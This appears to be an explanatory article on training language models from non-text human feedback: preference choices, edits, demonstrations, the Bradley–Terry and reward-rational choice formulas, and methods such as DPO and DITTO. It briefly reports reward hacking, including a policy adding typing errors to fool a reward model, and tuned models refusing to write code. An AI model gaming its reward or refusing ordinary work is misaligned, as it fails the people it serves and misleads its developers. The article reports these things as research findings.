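# Non-text forms of human feedback for training language models

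## What counts as feedback and how a language model learns from it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know from large collections of text and much of how they respond from people. Human feedback is anything a person does that developers record and use to change how a model behaves. In the best-known kind, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like it. There are many other kinds, most of which need no written comment.

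*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments on chatbot answers. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. The chatbot names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political offices change hands and that the latest sources are worth checking. The user could reply that this caveat is tiresome. They could also choose this answer over another (in the dataset, the alternative was "Jacob Zuma", a former president) or press a heart. They could delete the caveat and keep the rest, copy the name into an email, write the one-line answer they had wanted, or read half of the answer and leave. A developer can train a model on a record of any of these actions.

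Non-text feedback covers everything in that list except the comment. It includes edits and sample answers, even though these may consist entirely of words, because the signal is the act of changing or showing an answer. A recent survey, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), groups edits and sample answers with comments as "linguistic" feedback, but distinguishes prescriptive feedback, which supplies the improved text, from descriptive feedback, which discusses the text and leaves the model to work out the improvement. Only descriptive feedback is commentary. Non-text feedback also includes judgments of pictures, speech and robot movements. The natural standard of comparison for all these forms is the choice between two written answers, which most large training efforts have relied on.

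### From predicting text to imitating answers

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these token probabilities. This training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gave Bush's name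 and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

The first step towards the second kind of behaviour is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers attached and carry on with the same next-token training on those alone. An answer that a person wrote for the purpose is a demonstration. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y, training minimises

loss = −Σ log π(next token of y | x and the tokens of y so far)

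where π is the policy, the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds only 0.1. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one, needed only about 10,000 examples for this step, by Lambert's count.

Liu and colleagues name several limits of imitation. Good answers are expensive to write, a fixed set of them does not adapt when people's wishes change, and there is often no single correct answer to copy for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. SFT also gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Many people who could not write an excellent answer can still tell which of two is better, and the next step uses this ability.

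### From choices to a reward

A reward model is a second model that predicts, as a single number, how good people would find an output. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by removing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and putting in its place one that produces a score. They then fit the score to people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in reward into a probability:

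P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 2.0 and the Zuma answer at 0.5. From the gap of 1.5, the formula gives an 82% chance that a person picks Ramaphosa. If the person does, the loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) is 0.20 and the scores barely move. If the person picks Zuma, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes the two scores strongly towards each other. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss. As Liu and colleagues point out, choices between pairs reveal only differences in reward, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. This is a problem for hearts and star ratings, which people give to one answer without a second to compare it with.

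The policy then trains against the reward model. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the high scorers. Together with the fitting of the reward model, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage. The objective has two parts:

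maximise: average reward − τ × (distance of π from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty on it. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited number of noisy choices. Without the penalty, a policy can find outputs that score well but aren't good, which is called reward hacking.

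To see the effect of the penalty, suppose the two answers about South Africa are the only possible ones, and the starting model gives Ramaphosa 40% and Zuma 60%. The best policy under the objective multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. With τ = 1, Ramaphosa rises to 75%. With τ = 5, the penalty dominates and he reaches only 47%, while with τ = 0.25 he reaches 99.6%. The last setting is the best of the three if the reward model is right, but if it ranks the two answers the wrong way round, that setting puts almost all the probability on the wrong answer.

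Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. The rule for the best policy can be rearranged to give the reward as τ × log(tuned probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The two probabilities are those the tuned model and the starting model give to the answer. The extra term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. In the case above with τ = 1, the logarithms for the two answers differ by 1.5, which equals the gap in reward. DPO therefore puts these log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the scores and adjusts the policy directly to fit the choices people made. This is much simpler to run because the model need not generate new answers during training. But DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumptions, and Liu and colleagues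 judge that an explicit reward model can be the better option when data are scarce or those assumptions fail. Adoption took some months, and according to Lambert, the breakthrough models of late 2023 all depended on someone finding a lower learning rate.

As of 2026, these steps are part of a longer process. Lambert describes leading models as going through many rounds of training, including distillation, in which one model learns from several specialised ones, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For SFT, text from stronger models has largely replaced answers written by people. Human preferences have been replaced less, and the leading laboratories still treat them as a competitive advantage.

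### Four questions about a signal

Most of the acts in the opening list fit somewhere in this process, but in different places. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines feedback very generally, as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a signal. One of its examples is a Portuguese sentence meaning that the best food in the world is Portuguese, which a system translates as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". A person might give this translation a score of 0.7, mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error, or correct the two words. The score doesn't show that the translation reverses the meaning, whereas the marks show where the errors are and the edit corrects them.

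Researchers have classified feedback more finely, using six dimensions in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) and nine in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024). For language models, four distinctions matter most. Feedback is explicit if the person gave it on purpose and implicit if they left it behind while doing something else. It can concern one output alone or compare it with another. It can cover the whole output or only part of it. Finally, the person can either judge an output or show what they want.

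| Signal | On purpose or left behind | Absolute or relative | Whole or part | Judging or showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of two answers | On purpose | Relative | Whole | Judging |
| Pressing a heart | On purpose | Absolute | Whole | Judging |
| Marking a bad phrase | On purpose | Absolute | Part | Judging |
| Editing the answer | Either | Relative | Usually part | Showing |
| Writing the wanted answer | On purpose | Absolute | Whole | Showing |
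| Copying the answer | Left behind | Absolute | Either | Judging, by inference |
| Looking longer at a sentence | Left behind | Absolute | Part | Unclear |

Some of the cells are open to dispute. Metz and colleagues count a correction as relative feedback because it refers to the output it replaces. Kaufmann and colleagues class it as feedback on a single output, but allow that it can be read as a preference for the corrected version over the original. Both readings are workable. Treating the correction as feedback on a single output leads to SFT on the corrected text, while treating it as a preference leads to DPO on the pair. The word "implicit" is harder to pin down. Kaufmann and colleagues reserve it for side effects of actions that serve another purpose. Metz and colleagues also apply it to gestures and speech, because a machine needs a further model to interpret them. Kaufmann and colleagues'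 usage is clearer, since a person who waves a robot away means to tell it something.

Metz and colleagues also distinguish feedback a system asks for from feedback a person volunteers. This distinction is important for chatbots because thumbs-up buttons are optional, and a person who presses one probably had a strong reaction. The many who press nothing may be content, indifferent, or unaware of the button.

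The 2026 survey of complex feedback updates the scheme in two ways. It separates human signals from those produced by other models or automatic checks, which older classifications had less reason to do. It also extends the distinction between feedback on the whole and feedback on a part to agents, which are models that act through software tools. A person or a program might assess an agent's entire task, a stage of it or a single tool call. The survey also notes that developers often reduce rich feedback to a single score or a preference pair before training on it, which discards much of the information they collected. One response is to treat every signal as a choice from a set of options, an approach called reward-rational choice.

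### Beyond the choice between two texts

The time and cost of having someone choose between two answers vary widely. In the annotation logs of *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a judgment took just under a minute on average. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Lambert's figure for 2026 is higher, at about $1 and sometimes above $10. Long answers take more time to judge. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare long answers to deliberately hard questions about documents. Each choice took 419 seconds (about seven minutes), and the annotators still agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

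Price alone does not justify collecting other human signals, because a frontier model can supply the same kind of judgment for less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, and that model judgments have little noise but more bias. The better economic argument is that once someone has read the answers, they can give further signals in little extra time. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators who marked phrases they liked and disliked and ticked reasons for them, as well as choosing an answer, took 455 seconds, 9% longer than for the choice alone. A model then rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time, and each rewrite made a new preference pair, so the yield rose from one pair to about ten. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against just counting pairs, since some may be more useful for training than others. In *PERSONAJUDGE*,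 passively recording how people used the interface added no annotation time, whereas having them explain their reasoning aloud afterwards took roughly five times as long as the judgment itself.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable (about 0.69 bits at the 82% of the earlier example). It does not reveal whether the reader objected to a wrong name or to a fussy caveat. Kaufmann and colleagues note that reward models fitted to labels with so little information are prone to credit the wrong feature of an output. However, the 2026 survey reports an analysis of HelpSteer3, a dataset with choices, scores and comments on the same answers, in which the choices alone held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference. The scores and comments added only a little. This comparison strongly favors the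 choices, because the overall preference was defined as the majority of those same choices. The survey also limits the finding to broad preferences, and holds that tasks such as locating an error in a chain of reasoning require richer feedback.

People can also give feedback on outputs other than text, such as whether a picture is well composed, a synthetic voice sounds bored or a robot grips a glass too hard. They can compare these outputs just as they compare texts. Midjourney shows users several images for each prompt, and Lambert reports that companies of this kind train on which one the user picks. For a robot, people can compare recordings of two attempts, or they can take hold of the arm and move it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Losey and others on learning a reward model from such physical corrections.

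## Treating every signal as a choice

Before a reward model can learn from an edit or a silence, that feedback has to be converted into numbers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a single way to do this. It treats anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that the person tends to pick the option that best serves their goal. The paper is about robots, and one of its examples is a person who switches a robot off in a panic. This act is informative because the person could have let the robot carry on. They chose to stop it, so whatever it was about to do probably had a very low reward.

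### Options, outcomes and a formula

To apply the idea, a developer lists the options and works out what each would lead to. The second step is necessary because rewards belong to outcomes, such as an answer or a robot's path, and pressing a button is not yet an outcome. Jeon and colleagues call the rule that links options to outcomes the grounding. The probability that a person picks option c is then

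P(c) = e^(β × reward of c) / sum of e^(β × reward) over all the options

where the reward of an option is the reward of its outcome. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. (Papers on DPO often write β for the strength of the penalty, called τ above, which is a different quantity.)

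Jeon and colleagues defined their option sets for robot movements. For a chatbot they become:

| What the person does | Options | Outcome of each option |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between two answers | The two answers | The answer itself |
| Writes an answer (demonstration) | Every answer they could have written | The answer itself |
| Edits an answer (correction) | Every edit they could have made, including none | The edited answer |
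| Does nothing | Stepping in, or not | The changed or halted output, or the output as it was |
| Presses thumbs up or down | The two buttons | Up: the answer given. Down: the answer the person expected |

The entry for thumbs down is based on earlier studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how its performance compared with their expectations. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same method to describe the six types of feedback in its experiments.

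The developer can see the whole option set only in the first and last rows. Someone who writes an answer chooses from a set far too large to display, which makes a demonstration informative. But the developer has to guess what was in that set, and may guess wrong.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from the modest assumption that a person settles for options that are good enough, falling short of the best possible reward by some amount ε on average. Of the many patterns of choice that fit this description, the formula above gives the one that adds no further assumptions (formally, the one with the greatest entropy). Each ε corresponds to one value of β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

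### Three answers and four signals

Suppose a chatbot can give a short answer A, a medium answer B or a long answer C. If the user likes brevity, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. If the user likes detail, they are 0, 1 and 2. The learner, meaning the program that infers the reward, starts with even odds between the two and assumes β = 1. The exponentials it needs are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. Because the starting odds are even, Bayes' rule says that

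belief in brevity = P(signal if brevity) / (P(signal if brevity) + P(signal if detail))

Say the user sees A and B and chooses A. Someone who likes brevity would choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, and someone who likes detail would choose it with probability 1 / (1 + 2.72) = 0.27. The estimated probability that the user likes brevity therefore rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 73%.

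If the user writes A unprompted, the option set contains all three answers. The probabilities are now 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665 and 1 / 11.11 = 0.090, and the belief rises to 0.665 / 0.755 = 88%. Choosing A is stronger evidence here because the user passed over C as well as B.

Now suppose the chatbot gives C and the user can edit it. Editing takes effort, which Jeon and colleagues mention as a natural extension of their model. Let an edit to B cost 0.5 and an edit to A cost 1, and subtract these costs from the rewards:

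| Option | Net reward if brevity | Net reward if detail | Probability if brevity | Probability if detail | Belief in brevity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave C | 0 | 2 | 0.186 | 0.786 | 19% |
| Edit C into B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.175 | 64% |
| Edit C into A | 1 | −1 | 0.506 | 0.039 | 93% |

For the last row, the probability if the user likes brevity is e¹ / (e⁰ + e^0.5 + e¹) = 2.72 / 5.37 = 0.506. If the user likes detail, it is e⁻¹ / (e² + e^0.5 + e⁻¹) = 0.37 / 9.41 = 0.039. The belief that the user likes brevity is therefore 0.506 / 0.545 = 93%. If editing took no effort, the options would be the same as for writing from scratch, and the belief would again be 88%. The effort raises it because a user who likes detail already had an ideal answer and would be unlikely to work to make it worse.

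Leaving C unedited lowers the belief in brevity to 0.186 / 0.972 = 19%. The odds are then 4.2 to 1 in favour of detail, stronger evidence than the deliberate choice between A and B gave for brevity (2.7 to 1). A developer should be wary of this result because the calculation assumes that the user read C, knew that they could edit it and thought about doing so.

To combine different kinds of signals, the developer multiplies their odds. If a user chooses A over B (2.7 to 1) and later edits C into A (13 to 1), the combined odds are about 35 to 1, or 97%. This is the main practical attraction of the formalism, since the developer doesn't have to decide how much a click should count relative to an edit. Multiplying the odds does require the signals to be independent once the reward is known.

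In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon and colleagues point out that this independence fails when people can decide which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path has shown that no available correction was good enough. In simulations with a robot near lava, a learner inferred the reward better when it treated the choice of feedback type as evidence. But when the simulated person picked the type at random, doing so made the learner worse. According to the meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, reviewers first wondered whether the framework was more than a literature review, but were persuaded partly by this idea.

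### What a wrong β does

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A developer who trains on one kind of signal can therefore leave β at 1 and let training set the scale of the rewards. The choice of β matters when signals of unequal reliability are used to learn the same reward, because β then determines how much weight each signal gets.

Some kinds of feedback take more mental effort than others. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, had 144 people teach a program either to land a simulated spacecraft or to caption photographs. Picking out the best part of an attempt, or the part of a picture that justified a caption, took the most effort. Demonstrations and thumbs up or down took the least. More effort does not necessarily mean more error, but these results don't support using one β for every kind of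 feedback.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to measure β separately for each type of feedback. Their simulated person moved through a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the learner had to infer the value of each colour from demonstrations, from comparisons of two paths, or from when the person stopped the robot. In an earlier calibration stage, the person received four known sets of tile values and gave feedback five times for each set, as if those values were their own. The learner then chose the β that made this feedback most probable.

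When the simulated person was very noisy, fitting β led to much better choices than using the default of 1, and worked about as well as knowing the true β. Setting β too high did serious damage, while setting it too low did little. To see why, suppose the user in the three-answer example likes detail but writes A in a hurry. At β = 1, the learner still sees a 12% chance that the user likes detail, and at β = 0.5 it sees a 27% chance. At β = 5 the figure falls below 0.01%, so undoing that one slip would take a lot more evidence. If the user makes no mistakes, any positive β moves the learner toward the right preference. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side.

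That advice has a limit, because β also determines which question is worth asking next. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the order depends on β. Demonstrations carried more information with highly rational people, and comparisons carried more with noisy people, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. A noisy person who can write anything often writes something uninformative. In the three-answer example, the user writes B about 24% of the time regardless of their preference, and the learner learns nothing from B. Asking them to choose between A and C prevents that answer. Demonstrations have the advantage when the learner does not yet know which comparison to ask for.

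Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of tile values. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the piece keep sliding in its last direction if the player did nothing. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the learner could choose which type of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these p-values probably overstate the certainty. The study shows that β can differ enough between signals to matter, but gives little evidence of how it differs for chatbot users. Calibration would also be awkward with chatbot users, because it is much harder to have someone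 sincerely prefer a style of answer that isn't theirs than to tell them that red tiles are worth three points.

### What a wrong option set does

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye and they didn't notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

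The error can reverse an inference. Suppose a user who likes brevity sees B and C and picks B. The learner should then assign a 73% probability to the user liking brevity. If the log wrongly lists A as the rejected answer, the learner computes 27% from the same click. This is the worst pattern that Freedman and colleagues found. The learner wrongly assumes that the person's best option was available, and the option they actually chose is the worst in the assumed set.

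Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds with lava, with 24 cases for each of five patterns. They measured regret, the reward a robot loses by assuming the wrong options. The median regret was zero for every pattern, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The average was close to zero whenever the best option was both available to the person and in the learner's set. The worst pattern averaged 2.06, and regret reached 24.7 in a single case. They suggest assuming a larger option set when in doubt. In the example with B and C, a learner that assumed all three answers were on offer would have stayed at 50% instead of falling to 27%.

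When the user makes no edit, however, assuming a larger set of options can be the mistake. A user who doesn't know that answers can be edited has only one option, so leaving C alone is no evidence and the belief should stay at 50%. A learner that assumes two possible edits moves the belief to 19%. Freedman and colleagues' results include this pattern, in which the learner's set contains everything the person could do plus something better, with an average regret of 0.23. They drew most of their option sets at random, whereas real oversights are unlikely to be random. A developer who wants to learn from inaction would do better to record whether the user opened the editor or scrolled to the end than to assume a larger set.

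### People who teach, err and change their minds

Even with the right options and a good β, the formula describes a person who pursues a fixed goal and makes random mistakes. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward than one a designer would have written by hand.

People who know that a machine is learning from them may act differently. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a person who can walk on either the pavement or the grass, where both are fine. Someone who only wants to reach the other side takes either, but someone who wants to teach a robot that grass is allowed will choose the grass. A learner that expects teaching can draw stronger conclusions, but people who aren't teaching will badly mislead it. Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher is never better than taking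 a teacher's actions at face value.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid either for their own points or to instruct another player. The learner that took actions at face value did at least as well even with the people who were trying to teach, although the difference in that group was not significant. The teaching model fitted only 70% of those people better than the ordinary one did. Ignoring the teaching is therefore a fairly reassuring answer to this objection. Less reassuringly, they also report that a model that predicts people's behaviour better can still be worse for inferring what those people want.

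Systematic errors are harder to handle. For any positive β, the formula makes the better option more likely to be chosen. If most people prefer the worse answer because it sounds more plausible, no positive β can describe their choices, and the learner will fit a reward that favours the worse answer. More data strengthens the mistake. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that wrongly treating errors as random slips did far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one case, a simulated person who looked only a few steps ahead headed for a small reward nearby. A learner built on the assumption that the person could see the whole grid inferred that the larger, distant reward could not be worth much more. When the learner was given the correct type of error, some irrational behaviour was more informative than rational behaviour.

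Fitting β can partly compensate for such an error. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it helped when people were short-sighted or tended to judge an experience by its most intense moment. It did not help when they were too optimistic about their chances. Even with a fitted β, the learner often performed much worse than one that knew the true bias.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate a model of a person must be to infer that person's reward well. They proved that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. To construct this person, however, they had to distort behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that if choices respond smoothly to rewards,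 in a precise sense called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the real person and the model, so a better model gives a better guarantee. This condition fails in a simple navigation problem they describe, but it held for many of the natural biases they simulated. Small modelling errors also did little harm when they used human play in the game Lunar Lander.

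Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, brought the question to language models by giving each comparison its own β. A second language model reads the prompt, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias explains the choice. The weight is then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. A choice that looks sound gets a β near 1, and a suspect one gets a β near 0. Because D depends on the answer chosen, a person who avoids a well-known trap keeps their full weight.

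They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before this training, a small model, Mistral-7B, gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β reduced this to less than 2%. The choice of fixed value made no difference, as one would expect if β only rescales the reward. With a separate β for each comparison, the trained model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time.

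The improvement depended heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one point. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where its answers were consistently reversed. Since three-quarters of the simulated preferences were wrong, the method relied on the judge to identify which ones to trust, and a harder test would compare it with training on the judge's verdicts alone. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a model overrule what people chose, but say they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. That defence is reasonable for a probability puzzle with a correct answer, but it doesn't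 justify discounting someone's taste for short answers.

People also find out what they like as they go along. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the formula describes someone who knows their reward but fails to maximise it, not someone who is still learning it. The paper instead models the person as acting on an estimate of their own reward, and assumes that the estimate approaches the truth fast enough for the average error to shrink towards zero. Later choices then deserve more trust than early ones. Evidence for a β that varies from one choice to the next can also come from how long each choice takes, which the drift-diffusion model in psychology relates to how close the decision was.

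This still assumes that the user has one true preference. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises current models of feedback for assuming fixed preferences and a constant level of noise. Suppose a user chooses A over B on their phone in the morning and writes C at their desk in the afternoon. Multiplying the odds gives a 27% probability that the user prefers brevity, as if one of the two acts had been a mistake. A reward that depends on the setting could explain both acts without assuming a mistake, but the developer would have to record the setting and collect enough feedback in each one.

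## Learning from demonstrations

To give a demonstration, a person does the task themselves, such as writing an email, rather than judging the model's output. The developer then trains the model to do the same. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which roboticists call behaviour cloning. It copies what the person did without any record of why they did it.

The SFT loss gives every token of the demonstration equal weight, so the model is trained to reproduce a spelling mistake or a habit of apologising in the first line as much as a correct name. Even a faultless demonstration can cause problems if it contains a fact the model hasn't already learned, because training then pushes the model to assert something it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learn such examples slowly,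 and that the more of them a model has learned, the more often it hallucinates answers to other questions.

The loss also shows why SFT doesn't teach a model what to avoid. Suppose a demonstrated answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, and the model gives the token "Cyril" a probability of 70%. The loss on that token is 0.36 however the model divides the other 30%. The model could put all of that 30% on "President", which leads to an equally good answer, or on "Jacob", which leads to the wrong man. Someone comparing two answers would immediately tell these cases apart.

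### Small errors in long tasks

During SFT, the model always continues from the demonstrator's previous steps, but in use it continues from its own. If an agent booking a flight picks the wrong month, it reaches a screen that never appeared in the demonstrations, and it may not have learned how to go back.

An agent with a 2% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, finishes a 10-step task without a mistake 82% of the time (0.98^10) and a 50-step task 36% of the time. To finish 50 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 0.2% per step.

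Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this worry into a bound. Let T be the number of steps, each of which can cost at most 1. Let ε be the chance that the model departs from the demonstrator at a given step, measured in situations that the demonstrator would have reached. Then

expected cost of the model ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + ε × T²

The square comes from the worst case, in which the model never recovers. It has T chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. If it always recovered at once, the extra cost would be only ε × T. At 2% error over 50 steps, that would be one bad step on average. An agent that never recovers spends about 19 of the 50 steps off course, compared with about one step in a 10-step task. (The bound itself gives 50 here, which is no guarantee at all.)

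*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later gave a more encouraging theoretical result. It showed that with the logarithmic loss used for language models, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. This requires that the total reward stays within a fixed range and that the policy does not become harder to learn as tasks get longer. The result describes how quickly error falls with more data, so an agent that errs on 2% of steps and can't recover will still fail most 50-step tasks. One remedy is to have a person step in during the model's own attempts, which is a form of correction. Another is to train the model on its own outputs without further input from the person.

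### From four emails to a preference dataset

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, take the second approach with a method called DITTO, which assumes that whatever the person wrote is better than whatever the model would have written. Every model output can then serve as the rejected response in a preference pair, without extra work from the person.

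Suppose a student supplies a few emails, one of them asking their advisor for comments on a draft. DITTO proceeds as follows:

1. It runs a short round of SFT on the emails.
2. The resulting model writes several emails of its own for each prompt.
3. DITTO ranks the student's email first, the current model's emails second, and emails from earlier versions of the model below those.
4. It draws pairs from this ranking and updates the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), then returns to step 2.

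In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare the student's email with one from the current model, and 20% compare it with one from an earlier version. The remaining 10% compare an email from a later version of the model with one from an earlier version, on the assumption that the model improves with each round.

At first the model is identical to DPO's fixed starting model, so the formula gives the student's email a 50% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the student's email by 2 and lowers that of the model's email by 1. With τ = 1, the gap of 3 raises the chance to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05, so further training on this pair changes the model little. New emails from the improved model are harder to distinguish from the student's, so training on them changes the model more. When Shaikh and colleagues instead generated all the losing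 emails at the start, DITTO's win rate against the other methods fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Resetting the fixed starting model at every round lowered the win rate further, to 45.8%, probably because the model overfitted.

The researchers first tested DITTO on 20 authors, using seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which output sounded more like the author. DITTO won 71.7% of its comparisons on emails and blog posts and 82.5% on news articles, while plain SFT won 56.8% and 73.9%. They then recruited 16 people, many of them doctoral students who were used to prompting chatbots. Each person wrote two emails for each of two tasks, then judged outputs for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them.

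| Method | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| SFT on the same four emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no guidance | 27.3% |

The fourth row is a good argument for demonstrations. These people were practised at describing what they wanted, but four examples still worked better for them than their own descriptions.

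Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with choices between two answers. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of emails from the untuned model. Training on the 500 pairs gave much worse results than DITTO with the four demonstrations. Neither email in a typical pair resembled what the person wanted, so choosing the better one gave little information about what they wanted. Pairs from a model already tuned on the demonstrations worked better, but matching DITTO still took more than 500. The test involved only one person, who had helped invent the method, so the exact ratio of pairs to demonstrations deserves little weight. The explanation for the gap is still convincing, because a choice only shows which of the available answers a person prefers.

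DITTO took 15 minutes to train on seven demonstrations, compared with two minutes for SFT. Most of the benefit came from the first three or four demonstrations. The tuned models also lost other abilities, and some refused to write programs, giving replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues avoided this by keeping the changes in a small removable add-on and sending unrelated requests to the original model.

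### Working back to a reward

DITTO is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The earlier example, in which a user wrote the short answer A unprompted and so raised the estimated probability that they like brevity to 88%, was a simple example of inverse reinforcement learning.

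The calculation is easy with only two possible tastes, but in general a vast number of rewards can explain the same demonstrations, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good. Practical methods therefore look for a reward that separates the person's answers from the language model's. They alternate between training a reward model to score the person's answers above the language model's and training the language model to raise its score, until the reward model can no longer distinguish the two sets of answers. Shaikh and colleagues derive DITTO from this procedure by using the DPO rearrangement to merge the two steps into one.

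Unlike SFT, this approach uses a reward that can score answers nobody demonstrated, so the policy can learn from the low scores its mistakes receive. However, the reward model may learn to recognise human work by superficial features. For example, if the people who wrote the demonstrations made more typing errors than the model does, the reward model may treat typing errors as evidence of a human author, and the policy can then raise its score by adding some.

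Recent work has applied the idea to reasoning. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai and Provilkov (2025) showed a critic model pairs of answers, one from an expert and one from the policy. They trained the critic to identify the expert's answer and the policy to fool the critic. This method outperformed the others they tried that don't check answers automatically, on a number puzzle, mathematics problems and poetry. Poetry is the most interesting case because good poems are plentiful but no program can grade a new one.

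### Recording people at their computers

For an agent that operates a computer, a demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,625 such recordings for *OpenCUA* on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. The recordings cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites and average 18.6 steps each. People installed a recorder on their own machines, carried out tasks such as inserting a table with five rows and two columns into a slide, and then wrote down the goal.

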